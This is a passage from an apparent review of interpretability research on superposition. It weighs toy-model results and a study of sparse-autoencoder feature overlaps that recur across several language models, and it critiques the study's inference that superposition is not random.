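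Size alone doesn't separate real weights from interference. Bricken and colleagues also found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Its weights rise gradually from the group around zero to those for tokens typical of base64. The token "fr" appears in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French, so even its true association with base64 may be weak. To reproduce such an overlap, Olah and colleagues trained networks to combine features in random proportions instead of copying each one. Some settings produced a similar overlap, but the resemblance did not last when they trained the networks to convergence.

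Both definitions are also impractical for large models, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, too many to check each one against the loss. The team tried signs that are easier to compute for whether a weight is real, including its size, its average effect on the output and how often it has any effect. In the toy model, these signs missed many real weights but did much better at keeping the ones that mattered most to the loss. Olah and colleagues suggest measuring the true effect of a few weights in a large model to check whether the same signs work there.

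Another of their toy models bears more directly on which features share dimensions. It has two sets of 100 features, and each input activates two features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This matches the harmless negative overlaps that Elhage and colleagues found between anticorrelated features.

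Bricken and colleagues propose a similar explanation for a neuron in their language model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages rarely occur together, so combining them does little harm. However, the neuron's activity is positive for all of them, so the model also needs other neurons to tell them apart. The Arabic feature has substantial weight on at least 27 of the layer's 512 neurons.

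### Overlaps that recur in other models

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal in the Noise* that some overlaps between features recur in two small language models with different architectures, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. This is surprising if the unwanted weights differ from one seed to the next. They used existing sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents per layer and measured interference between two latents as the cosine between their directions. To check whether the latents had related meanings, they compared short descriptions of them written by a language model.

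The team collected pairs with a cosine above 0.4 and clearly different descriptions, then kept those for which the other model had a pair with similar descriptions. This left 459,229 pairs. One recurring combination joins places with data types in programming languages. The number of pairs alone does not show that the models agree more than chance would predict, because a single layer's dictionary contains over 500 million pairs and the descriptions only have to match loosely.

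The stronger evidence comes from three larger models that were not used in the selection: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The researchers put text that activates one feature of a recurring pair before a prompt, and measured how often tokens related to the other feature rose into the 30 most likely next tokens. For places, numbers and science, text from strongly overlapping features had this effect more often than random text in all nine combinations of topic and model, and eight of the differences were statistically significant.

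The effects were small, from 0.3 to 6 percentage points, and they were not clear for several other topics. In two of the nine cases, text from features with weaker overlap did slightly better than text from strongly overlapping features. In the small models that supplied the pairs, text from strongly overlapping features beat random text significantly in only three of six cases and did worse in two. If overlapping directions caused the effect, we would expect it to be at least as reliable in the models where the team had measured the overlap.

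Gong and colleagues argue that their results count against theories in which polysemanticity is an accident of training. In their summary for the ICLR 2026 conference, they write that superposition in large language models is "NOT random". This inference is reasonable for the recurring pairs, because chance collisions would rarely join the same pair twice. But the team selected pairs that recur, so many other overlaps could still be accidental.

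For independent features, the tradeoff often doesn't determine which features overlap, so it doesn't predict that the same pairs will recur either. A shortage of dimensions also doesn't require overlaps as large as the threshold that Gong and colleagues used. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, and 32,768 directions spread evenly over them would have a typical cosine of about 0.04, a tenth of that threshold.

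The same large overlaps more likely appear twice because of relations in the text. Similar training texts contain the same features together, and a positive overlap between features that often occur together can be constructive interference. Gong and colleagues suggest one such link between a feature that responds to "Beethoven" and an overlapping feature for frustration and suffering, since texts about the composer often discuss his deafness. Text about one topic could then raise the probability of words from the other in any good language model, whether or not the two features' directions overlap.

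The team asked two language models whether they could find any deeper association within each pair, and at least one model found one for only 27.7% of the pairs. In another test, a language model chose the more closely related of two pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It picked the pair with the larger overlap 64.3% of the time, so the overlaps partly reflect relations in meaning that the descriptions don't capture. The pairs for which neither model found an association could reflect statistical patterns that are hard to put into words, inaccurate descriptions, or latents that mix several features.

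The more closely an overlap follows relations in the training text, the less of it is hallucinated. Stable groupings are therefore evidence that the data influence which features share neurons, but not that the network accepts false correlations to fit more true ones.

The two sets of results are compatible if large overlaps tend to reflect the text and the many small ones depend on the random seed. To test this, researchers could measure how much more often than chance one model's large overlaps recur in another. They could also count how often the features in each pair are active in the same passages. Overlaps between features that occur together no more often than chance would be the best candidates for hallucinated correlations.
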